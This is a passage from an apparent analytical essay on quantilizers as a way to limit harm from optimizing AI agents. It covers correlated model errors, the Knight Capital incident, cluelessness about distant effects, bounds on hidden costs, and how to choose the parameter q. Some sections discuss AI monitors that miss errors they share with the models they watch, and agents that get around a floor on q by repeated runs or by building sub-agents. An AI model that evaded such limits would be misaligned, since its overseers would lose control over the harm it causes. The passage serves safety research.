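AI systems from different companies already share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

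Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, because employers should agree about applicants who are plainly unsuitable.

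Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If all forecasters' errors have the same variance, averaging many forecasts removes about 80% of that variance when the correlation is 0.2, but at most 23% when it is 0.77.

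These comparisons depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models with no meaningful link between them can still agree more often than chance predicts, because both may get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. This weakens the claim that the models are unusually alike, especially in studies that ignore question difficulty. The reason for the agreement matters less to a hospital whose copies of a model all fail on the same difficult patient, because the harm is the same.

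Shared methods can also have advantages. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Peng and Garg in which a shared rule can help applicants find a suitable match but increases the risk for some of them. It also describes theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but leaves society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

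None of these studies tested quantilizers, and perfect sampling of human actions would remove errors that come from imperfect models. The studies are most relevant to the score. If a language model does the scoring, its mistakes will affect every copy that uses it, and switching to another company's model may not help much.

### Speed and the limits on people

People can do only so much damage before they get tired or somebody stops them, but software doesn't tire and can act faster than people can stop it. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that routed its orders. The SEC, the US regulator of securities markets, found that Knight had left an unused function in the program and then installed new code incorrectly. Certain orders then triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete.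 While processing 212 customer orders, the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes.

According to the SEC's order, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it would have to buy back. The loss was about $115 per trade, and a large firm would hardly notice a single loss of that size. A person entering an order every ten seconds would need more than five years of full-time work to send 4 million, and would surely have questioned the orders within the first hour.

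The Knight incident shows that a long run of ordinary-looking actions can do damage that can't be predicted from the rate of harm per human action, since human traders can't make the same mistake 4 million times in one morning. It isn't evidence of how much quantilizing amplifies harm, because Knight's program was faulty and did not copy human traders.

Colleagues, police and courts also limit the harm people do, and records of human behavior already reflect their effect. An agent that samples exactly from human behavior keeps some of this protection. If people don't steal because they fear prison, an agent that copies them won't steal either. But prison also stops offenders from continuing, and a program can't be imprisoned. The problem is worse if the agent samples what people would do next given everything it has done so far. Once it has committed a crime, it is copying people who have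 committed that crime. In the Swedish registers, people with one violent conviction were about 11 times as likely to get another as the average person was to get one at all.

Large harms also tend to need the help of many people, any of whom may refuse or report what is happening. That safeguard disappears if copies of one agent fill all the roles. Suppose two officers each mistake one false missile alarm in 100 for a real attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same false alarm one time in 10,000, compared with one time in 100 for two copies that make exactly the same mistakes.

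### Correcting every copy at once

A common reply is that copies are easier to supervise than people. A developer can correct every copy overnight, but when one pharmacist learns from a mistake, other pharmacists may go on making it for years. Volume also makes ordinary harms easier to find. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would appear about ten times a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day. A pharmacist who approves 200 orders a shift would see it about once every 500 shifts.

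This is a strong reply for frequent harms that each hurt a few people, because developers could start with a few copies, measure the rate of harm and add more copies only if the rate was low enough. But the first catastrophe may leave nobody to correct the copies, so the reply is weak for harms of that kind. Only checks that work before an action takes effect can lower that risk.

Monitoring also has to work at the speed of the system. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 automated emails that identified the error. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an account by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. Knight had introduced the fault in an update, so central control was also part of the danger.

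Using a second AI system as the monitor would solve the speed problem but could leave shared errors undetected. When Kim and colleagues had one language model grade the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

A simple limit on the total can stop errors before anyone understands them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order entry. Orders therefore kept going out after the firm had passed its own capital limits, while the technology staff searched for the fault. An automatic stop at those limits would have stopped the orders without anyone having to identify which ones were wrong.

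## Ordinary actions with large unforeseen consequences

Road deaths and fraud settlements follow soon enough after an action for someone to count them. But a drive to the shops may also change the lives of people not yet born, in ways nobody will ever measure. If these effects are large, the base costs in the earlier tables are far too low.

Taylor raised this problem in 2015 and left it open. Most ordinary actions might have very good or very bad distant consequences, and a very intelligent system might be able to predict which actions have which. The good and bad effects of human actions could cancel out on average even if the harm alone were enormous. A quantilizer might cause most of that harm without the benefits that offset it.

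### How selection can spoil a harmless average

Suppose half of all human actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average effect is zero, so an agent that copies people exactly does no harm on balance. But Taylor's quantilizer theorem requires a cost that is never negative, so each bad action costs 1,000, each good one costs nothing, and the base cost is 500.

At $q = 0.01$ the bound on expected cost is 50,000, which is useless because no action can cost more than 1,000. What the quantilizer really does depends on how many of the actions it keeps are bad:

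| Share of kept actions that are bad | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 600 | +200 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 51% | 510 | 490 | −20 |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | −200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

If the score is independent of the hidden effects, we should expect the result in the second row, where quantilizing does no more damage than imitation. If the score favors the bad actions, the result can be much worse. In the last row, the harm only doubles, which is small compared with earlier examples, but all of the benefit is lost.

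A slight bias toward keeping bad actions is enough to matter. If quantilizing raised the measured score by 10 points, but 50.5% of the actions it kept were bad, the hidden losses would cancel the gain.

### What hidden benefits do to the guarantee

Carey studies the general version of this problem, which he calls a robust reward problem. The designers know the score $U(a)$ and the human distribution $\gamma$. They do not know the hidden effect $h(a)$, which can be good or bad, and an action's true value is $U(a) + h(a)$. They assume only that people's hidden effects are not too bad on average:

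$$\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) \ge -k.$$

Benefits offset harms in this version of $k$, so its value in the example above is 0 instead of 500. The designers want the strategy with the highest expected true value under the worst hidden effects that satisfy the condition. Which strategy that is depends on how good or bad a hidden effect can be.

Suppose first that no hidden benefit can exceed $b$, while harms can be of any size. We can then treat every shortfall from the best possible effect as a cost. The shortfall $b - h(a)$ is never negative, and among people it averages at most $b + k$. By Taylor's argument, the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most $(b + k)/q$, so its average hidden effect is at least

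$$b - \frac{b + k}{q} = -\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1 - q}{q}\,b.$$

With $b = 0$, this is Taylor's original result. Carey proves that in this case no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right $q$, which may be 1. The worst arrangement puts the harm on whichever action the agent overrepresents most, so Taylor's optimality argument applies again.

Even small hidden benefits greatly weaken the guarantee. With $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the worst average hidden effect is −10 if there are no hidden benefits, but −109 if an action can have a hidden benefit of 1. In the example with effects of ±1,000, the worst case is −99,000 if benefits can offset harms and −50,000 if only harms count. Offsetting lowers $k$ but does not fix the bound, because the good average effect of human actions may depend on actions that the quantilizer discards.

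The second case reverses the limits, so hidden harm cannot exceed $L$ but benefits can be of any size. An optimizer loses at most $L$, and an imitator loses at most $k$. A quantilizer can also lose $L$, because every action it keeps might do the maximum harm while a huge benefit among the discarded actions keeps the human average acceptable. The quantilizer also scores lower than the optimizer.

To put numbers on this, take the earlier example in which imitation scores 50 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ scores 90, with $k = 0.1$, and suppose that the best single action scores 95. With unlimited hidden benefits, the guarantees are:

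| Largest possible harm, $L$ | Imitation | Quantilizer | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.9 | 70 | 75 |
| 60 | 49.9 | 30 | 35 |

Optimization has the best guarantee in the first row and imitation in the second. Carey proves that the guarantee of any other strategy is at most a weighted average of these two, so it cannot exceed the better one. These results don't justify optimizing in general, because a guarantee that the agent will do nothing worse than the largest possible harm is worthless if that harm is the end of civilization.

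In the third case, harms and benefits are both unlimited, and only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. An agent that doesn't match the human distribution exactly must take some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, and the agent chooses the first 51% of the time. If the first has a hidden effect of −1 million and the second of +1 million, people average zero and the agent averages −20,000. Because the effects can be arbitrarily large, the agent's average loss can be too.

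Carey thinks the third case fits a fully general, autonomous agent best, because its actions could have consequences across the whole future. He leaves open whether some useful tasks fit the first case, where selection is worthwhile.

### Why a drive to the shops might cause deaths

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives a reason to take large hidden effects seriously, even for trivial actions. She imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of them would have conceived a child that day, and the delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does, including having children, follows partly from the stop.

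In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use the example of driving to a supermarket for milk. A single trip carries a significant risk of changing who is born. They cite figures that the average US motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. About one motorist in 100 will therefore be in a fatal accident. Once a trip has replaced 100 future motorists with 100 different ones, it has probably caused about one fatal accident and prevented about one. They think the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each eventually reach the thousands or even millions.

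Greaves argues that such effects don't fade, because the number of changed identities grows with each generation. The effects also don't cancel out exactly. If 10,000 independent effects each save or end one life, the net result will typically be about 80 lives saved or lost. With a million effects, it will typically be about 800. Helping the old lady may therefore be much better or much worse than walking past, and nobody can know which.

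In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance to attack consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument: if consequentialism were true, we could hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because its distant effects are unknowable. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

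MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the problem is worse for non-consequentialists who think avoiding harm to others matters more than benefiting them. In one of their thought experiments, you can earn $1 by rolling a pair of magic dice with unknown numbers on their faces. A total below the dice's average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. Most people who hold this view would refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble with more lives at stake, so they should also refuse to drive, and more generally should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as an argument against the usual way of weighing harms and benefits.

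Taylor's cost is even more one-sided because it ignores benefits. At the US rate of one death per 91 million miles, a five-mile trip has about one chance in 18 million of killing someone. If the same trip eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, counting only the deaths it causes makes its cost 1.8 billion times higher than the crash risk alone. No one would set a tolerance high enough to allow such a trip, and careful and drunk drivers would have nearly the same cost.

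So designers should not add up every distant harm and ignore the distant benefits, but that doesn't mean they should always let benefits offset harms. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an ambulance whose AI system will run over a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Everyone in the town might be safer on average with this ambulance, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. A cost function that subtracted lives saved from lives lost would count that killing as a benefit. For foreseeable harms like this one, there is a good case for counting only the harm.

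### Whether a score can select distant effects

One reply to Taylor's worry is that a quantilizer cannot favor effects that nobody can predict. The main support comes from Greaves, who argues that for every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator arises because nobody helped her. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out, and only the foreseeable effects affect the comparison between helping and not helping.

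Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favoring any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single color, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colors gives it one tenth. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails. Medical statistics depends on similar assumptions, and the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that there is no other natural way to divide the possibilities.

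Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, adds an explanation based on how fragile the causal chain is. A light switch turns on a lamp in almost any weather, whoever is in the room. But if a child named Max exists because someone helped an old lady across the road, many other details also had to be just right. Friederich calls this second kind of causation sensitive. It is not obvious how ranking plans by this month's profit would also sort them by such sensitive effects.

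Other distant effects are much less fragile. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so we cannot simply give them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to the simple kind in the roadside example. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

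A score could easily favor the more robust kind of effect. If a hospital's agent earns points for quick recoveries, it may choose antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria. Heavy use of these drugs predictably breeds resistant bacteria that harm patients years later, although no one can predict any single death.

Even a very weak tendency for higher-scoring actions to have worse hidden effects can do damage. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, hidden effects are still ±1,000, and the average hidden effect falls linearly with score, with a correlation of −0.01. Keeping only the top 1% of actions then lowers the average hidden effect by about 27, and keeping only the top millionth lowers it by about 50. These losses are tiny compared with Taylor's bound, but they could exceed the agent's gain in score. To detect such a weak correlation, researchers would need to know the distant effects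 of nearly 40,000 actions.

Better prediction weakens the reply only if the score depends on the distant future. Taylor imagined a system that could foresee butterfly effects, but a quantilizer ranks actions by their score alone. If the score is this month's profit, foreseeing a dictator in the 22nd century doesn't change the ranking. If the score is the firm's value in 100 years, the agent would rank actions partly by how they affect the firm through everything else that happens in the century. Designers who want to keep a quantilizer from selecting actions for their butterfly effects should therefore prefer scores that cover a short period. Distant goals also call for caution because, according to Friederich, serious attempts to shape the far future are hard to predict and liable to backfire.

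This reply assumes that distant effects are unrelated to the score, or nearly so, which Taylor's bound does not need to assume. The assumption seems right for who gets born after a trip to the shops, but doubtful for antibiotics. The reply also doesn't justify ignoring harms we can foresee. MIT's notes make a similar point in answer to Lenman, that saving someone matters just as much when the same action may affect other people in ways we cannot know.

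### Limiting the cost to one event

Designers can avoid the offsetting problem by defining the cost as the probability of a specific event, such as "this drug order kills the patient within a week". A probability is never negative, so the $p/q$ limit applies, and hidden benefits elsewhere cannot weaken it.

However, designers need to limit how long afterward and how indirectly an action can lead to the event and still count as causing it. Without such a limit, a trip to buy milk could count as causing "a world war" by changing who grows up to lead a country. About as many trips would prevent a war, but counting only the wars caused would ignore those.

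The boundary is hard to draw with a general rule. Ignoring all harms below some probability fails because, as MacAskill and Mogensen point out, a threshold that lets someone ignore a small chance of killing one person would also let them ignore the same chance of killing a million. Ignoring harms that other people choose to inflict also fails, because an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator shares responsibility for the murders the dictator's soldiers commit.

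*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to set aside the consequences about which a decision-maker is clueless. For a quantilizer, a rule of this kind would exclude the dictator in the 22nd century but could still count antibiotic resistance, however slowly it develops. But designers are also clueless about many of the hidden costs that led them to use a quantilizer, so setting aside everything they could not foresee would exclude much of what the bound was supposed to cover.

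A short list of specific events with time limits is cruder but easier to defend. It provides a real guarantee for those events and no protection against anything else, including slow harms that appear after the deadline.

### Measuring cost against a default action

Taylor suggested another definition, which compares each action with doing nothing. If $V$ is the true value of the outcome, the cost is

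$$c(a) = \max\{0,\; E[V \mid \text{do nothing}] - E[V \mid a]\}.$$

An action has a cost only if its expected result is worse than that of doing nothing. The possible harms and benefits of an action offset each other in this expectation, but the benefits of one action can't reduce the cost of another.

How much this helps depends on whose expectations we use. In the example with effects of ±1,000, someone who could not tell good actions from bad would expect each action's effect to average zero. If doing nothing also averages zero, every action has a cost of zero, and so does the base distribution. Someone who could foresee every effect would still find a base cost of 500. But if the judge knows only what the designers know, the cost also leaves out harms the designers failed to think of. The definition works best with a judge who knows more than the designers but cannot trace every effect,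 such as a panel of experts who examine the results a year later. They would notice poisoned patients but would not know which children had been born because of a drug order.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard of harmlessness. MacAskill and Mogensen take an example from Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. Inaction changes who is born just as action does, so its distant effects are no easier to know. Hajek goes further in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, doubting the foundations of theories that judge an action by comparing its actual consequences with what would have happened otherwise. One way he considers to rescue them is to look only at short-term consequences, described in not too much detail.

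A bad default can also hide ordinary harms. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying without treatment, a 1% chance with the right drug and a 20% chance with a cheap substitute. Ordering the substitute counts as harmless if the default is doing nothing, but it adds 19 percentage points to the risk of death if the default is a pharmacist's usual order.

Usual human practice is therefore a better default for the hospital, but any harm that is part of that practice has zero cost by definition. In a society that relied on forced labor, an agent could work people to death and still have a measured cost of zero.

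## How much harm to accept and which q to choose

Once designers have decided what counts as a cost and estimated the base cost $k$, they still have to choose $q$. The simplest way is to name a tolerance $t$, the highest expected cost per action that they will accept. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $k/q$, so it stays within the tolerance if

$$q \ge \frac{k}{t}.$$

For a specific catastrophe, the probability $p$ replaces $k$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the same rule in *Embedded Agency* and then ask where designers would get either number.

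An error in the base cost changes the answer by the same factor. Suppose the designers choose $q = 0.01$ because they believe the human rate is one in 100 million, with a tolerance of one in a million:

| True human rate | Smallest $q$ within the tolerance | Highest risk at $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
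| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, even plain imitation exceeds the tolerance. Tenfold errors are common. Kirwan's experienced analysts were off by more than a factor of ten in over a quarter of their estimates.

Designers who are unsure of the rate should usually choose the larger $q$, which sacrifices less performance than one might expect. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 10% average 1.8. Moving from $q = 0.01$ to $q = 0.1$ therefore gives up about a third of the gain and cuts the bound on harm by a factor of ten. The exception is a task that people rarely accomplish, where the same change can also make success ten times less likely.

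### Limits that regulators already use

Regulators in several industries have specified how much risk they accept. Under US and European aviation guidance, any failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. It also aims to keep a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a yearly risk of death intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable at 1 in a million.

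These limits are hard to apply to a quantilizer. An agent that flew an airliner and made one decision a second would have to keep its risk of disaster below about one in 3.6 trillion per decision. At $q = 0.01$, human pilots could cause a disaster at most once in 360 trillion decisions, and by the rule of three, confirming this would take about a quadrillion decisions without a disaster. Aircraft engineers calculate rates this low by combining the failure rates of independent parts, but designers have no comparable way to calculate how often a pilot will make a fatal choice.

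The British limit for the public is much looser, but US driving exceeds it. With 36,640 deaths a year among 340 million people, the yearly risk of dying on US roads is about 1 in 9,300. If one agent drove everywhere for everyone in the US, the rule would require a $q$ slightly above 1, but $q$ cannot exceed 1.

The nuclear goal raises a different problem because it is relative to ordinary risk. If a quantilizer had to cause less than a thousandth of the harm that people cause in the same job, no $q$ would guarantee that, because even perfect imitation causes as much harm as people do.

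Tolerances also depend on who bears the risk and how many people could die. Workers know the dangers of their jobs and receive wages for facing them, which is one reason to allow them ten times the public's risk. A limit for single deaths is far too loose for disasters that could kill millions.

### As safe as a careful human driver

Regulators can avoid naming a number by requiring a machine to be at least as safe as the people it replaces. Britain wrote this standard into law for driverless cars in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. It cannot authorize any vehicle under the act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles, and it was still consulting on a draft in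 June 2026.

That month, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft rules required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, without favoring any one method.

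The standard then depends on who counts as a careful and competent driver. Britain's Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets this driver's standard above the average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The department considered a numerical target, such as matching the safest $y$% of drivers, but decided against one, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. It proposes to assess behavior instead, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. Any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Choosing which drivers to include amounts to choosing a reference class, which a quantilizer's designers must also do.

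The best crash data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, the second of which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a third, based on insurance claims. In all three, Waymo's cars did much better than human drivers:

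| Waymo miles without a driver | What researchers counted | Reduction against the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes with serious injuries | 85% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
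| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |

The insurance result was nearly as good against recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, with 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo supplied the data for that study and conducted the 56.7-million-mile study itself, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, reductions this large in both crash reports and insurance claims are strong evidence that these cars are safer than the average driver where they operate.

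These results are weaker evidence that the cars meet the legal standard, because the benchmarks describe ordinary drivers rather than careful ones. They also provide little evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the average US rate would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it kills less often than average drivers. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

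### Why matching people differs from multiplying their harm

If a quantilizer may cause no more harm than humans do, the tolerance equals the base cost $k$. The smallest permitted $q$ is then $k/k = 1$, so Taylor's bound guarantees compliance only for plain imitation. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ might also comply, because its actual amplification could be 1 or less, but finding out would require measuring its crashes. Waymo's safety record is based on this kind of measurement, not on a bound.

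Designers who copy people safer than the benchmark can set $q$ below 1 and still guarantee the benchmark level of safety. If they could sample drivers who had 85% fewer serious crashes than average, $q = 0.15$ would guarantee average safety. But the British act compares machines with careful drivers, so designers who copy careful drivers would need $q = 1$ to guarantee the same level of safety.

The two standards also affect the public differently. If a machine takes over trips that people would have made anyway and crashes as often as they would have, total harm stays the same. A machine that causes ten times the harm adds nine deaths for every one that people would have caused, and somebody has to justify the added deaths. Even a fleet that matches human drivers can add deaths if cheap rides lead people to travel more, a problem that the act's second aim addresses.

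### The best q when usefulness counts

A tolerance for harm sets the lowest acceptable $q$, but whether to go that low depends on what designers gain from selection and what they might lose. As Carey states the guarantee, the agent's true value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$.

Suppose that human scores are spread evenly from 0 to $B$, in the same units as the hidden cost. The top fraction $q$ then has scores from $B(1-q)$ to $B$, with an average of $B(1 - q/2)$. The guaranteed value is

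$$V(q) = B\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right) - \frac{k}{q}.$$

To find its highest point, set the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero:

$$-\frac{B}{2} + \frac{k}{q^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{B}}.$$

Putting this $q$ back into the formula gives a guaranteed value of $B - \sqrt{2kB}$.

| Base cost, $k/B$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed value at the best $q$ | Expected value of imitation |
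|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0014 | $0.999B$ | $0.50B$ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.014 | $0.99B$ | $0.50B$ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | $0.86B$ | $0.49B$ |
| 1 in 10 | 0.45 | $0.55B$ | $0.40B$ |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once $k$ reaches $B/2$, no value of $q$ guarantees a gain.

This method can allow risks that a human-equivalence standard would forbid. Take a five-mile delivery worth between $0 and $20, depending on how well the driver handles it, and count each death as a loss of $10 million (both figures are invented). At the US death rate, $k$ is about 55 cents. The best $q$ is then 0.23, which guarantees a value of about $15.30 per delivery, compared with $9.45 for imitation. But the agent could kill up to 4.3 times as many people as human drivers do. The calculation still favors the agent because it offsets deaths with customers' convenience, even though the people killed may not be customers.

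The best $q$ also depends on the shape of the human scores. When designers discard a small share of the kept actions from the bottom, the average score rises by that share of the gap between the average kept score and the lowest one. The worst-case cost rises by the same share of $k/q$. They should therefore stop when

$$\text{average kept score} - \text{lowest kept score} = \frac{k}{q}.$$

With evenly spread scores, the gap shrinks quickly as $q$ falls, because no score can exceed $B$. With a bell curve, the best actions keep getting better as $q$ falls. If the bell curve has the same standard deviation as the even spread and $k$ is a millionth of $B$, the best $q$ is about 0.000016, compared with 0.0014 for the even spread. Designers who knew the base cost exactly could still get $q$ wrong by a factor of about 90 if they misjudged the top of the human range. Carey shows in *When to use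 quantilization* that if there is any hidden cost, shrinking $q$ to zero is never best unless the average human score is infinite.

An error in $k$ matters somewhat less here than under a fixed tolerance. With evenly spread scores, a tenfold error changes the best $q$ by a factor of only about 3.2. But the loss can still be serious. Designers who believed $k$ was $0.01B$ would choose $q = 0.14$. If $k$ were really $0.1B$, that choice would guarantee only $0.22B$, a little over half of what imitation would achieve.

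### The option to do nothing

In 2016, Taylor described a version in which the agent may decline to act. Taylor assumed that the score's absolute error is at most $k$ on average over human actions, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The agent chooses a probability $\alpha$ of acting, and a distribution over actions to use if it acts, so as to do as well as possible under the worst true values that fit these assumptions.

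If the agent acts, its best distribution is a quantilizer's. If it acts with probability $\alpha$, its overall guarantee is $\alpha$ times the quantilizer's, so it should always act if the quantilizer's guarantee is positive and never if it is negative. With scores spread evenly from 0 to $B$, the agent acts when $k$ is below $B/2$ and otherwise does nothing.

That threshold assumes that the worst human action scores no better than doing nothing. If scores ran from 100 to $100 + B$, an agent with $k$ somewhat above $B/2$ should still act, but only by imitating people.

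Hidden benefits don't weaken this guarantee, because $k$ limits errors in both directions instead of letting good and bad errors cancel out. But $k$ must then include every unforeseen benefit as well as every harm. If ordinary actions have enormous distant effects, $k$ will exceed $B/2$ for almost any task, and the agent will almost never act.

### A dial that seems to improve results

Demski and Garrabrant mainly worry about how people will set q, which they describe as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure".

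An invented example shows how this could happen. Scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and one human action in a million is a disaster that scores at the very top. The designers start with imitation, try 100 actions at each setting, and lower $q$ tenfold whenever nothing goes wrong:

| $q$ | Average score | Chance of disaster per action | Chance of a disaster in 100 trial actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
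| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 1 in 100 | 63% |

About nine times in ten, the designers would reach the last row without having seen a disaster, and every earlier step would have raised the score. Trial and error is therefore a bad way to set $q$ for rare harms, even if the designers move slowly and watch carefully.

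The objection does not show that small values of $q$ are always dangerous. If the disasters had scored at random, their frequency would have stayed at one in a million in every row. But the early results would have looked about equally clean in either case, so the designers could not have used them to tell which case they were in.

### Measuring the score's error

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, accepts that designers know neither the hidden cost nor how much of it is too much. Gillen proposes setting $q$ according to how well the agent's value estimate predicts the true value of ordinary human actions, which designers can measure. They would check the estimate on actions kept out of its training and calculate an upper limit on its average error. The limit on error under the agent's own choices grows roughly in proportion to $1/q$, and the agent picks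 the strategy with the best guaranteed value. The agent can safely optimize harder as the estimate improves.

The resulting strategy is often a quantilizer, though in some of Gillen's simulated examples it also excludes the highest-scoring actions. A commenter objected that people would always want a little more optimization and would realize too late that they had crossed a threshold. Gillen replied that people might be less tempted to change a $q$ derived from theory than one chosen by hand.

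Upper limits of this kind can be far above the true value. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its true error rate was about 1.8%. If $k$ were overestimated ninefold in the same way, the $q$ calculated as best for evenly spread scores would be three times too large, which is a mistake on the safe side.

Rare harms are the harder problem. Suppose the worst possible harm is $M$, and people check $n$ human actions and find no hidden cost. By the rule of three, $k$ could still be as high as $3M/n$. To show that it is below $B/2$, so that the agent should act at all, they need

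$$n > \frac{6M}{B}.$$

In the delivery example, $M$ is $10 million and $B$ is $20, so designers would need 3 million clean deliveries. Road statistics cover far more driving than that, but few other jobs have records that extensive. Someone must also judge the true value of every action checked, including harms nobody thought to put in the score.

### Floors, narrow jobs and refusals

To stop people from gradually lowering $q$, a company or regulator could set a minimum before anyone sees results. A minimum of 0.01, for example, would cap the multiplier $1/q$ at 100. But the minimum is only as reliable as the estimate of $k$ used to choose it, and hard tasks may be impossible at any $q$ it allows.

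People can also get around a floor on $q$ without changing $q$. If a user runs a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ a hundred times and keeps the highest-scoring result, the combined multiplier can reach 10,000. The floor therefore has to cover every step between the human distribution and the final action. It also has to cover any agents the quantilizer builds, because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a quantilizer has no special reason to make them quantilizers too.

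Narrow jobs help more, because they limit $M$. For example, suppose an agent can issue refunds of at most $50, each worth between $0 and $10 to the company in goodwill, and human staff lose an average of 5 cents per refund through hidden mistakes and favors. The best $q$ is 0.1, which guarantees $9 per refund, compared with $4.95 for imitation. About 30 clean refunds would show that the agent should act, instead of 3 million deliveries, and no single refund can lose more than $50 even if the estimate of $k$ is badly wrong. A million bad refunds could still lose $50 million, so the company would also need to limit the daily total.

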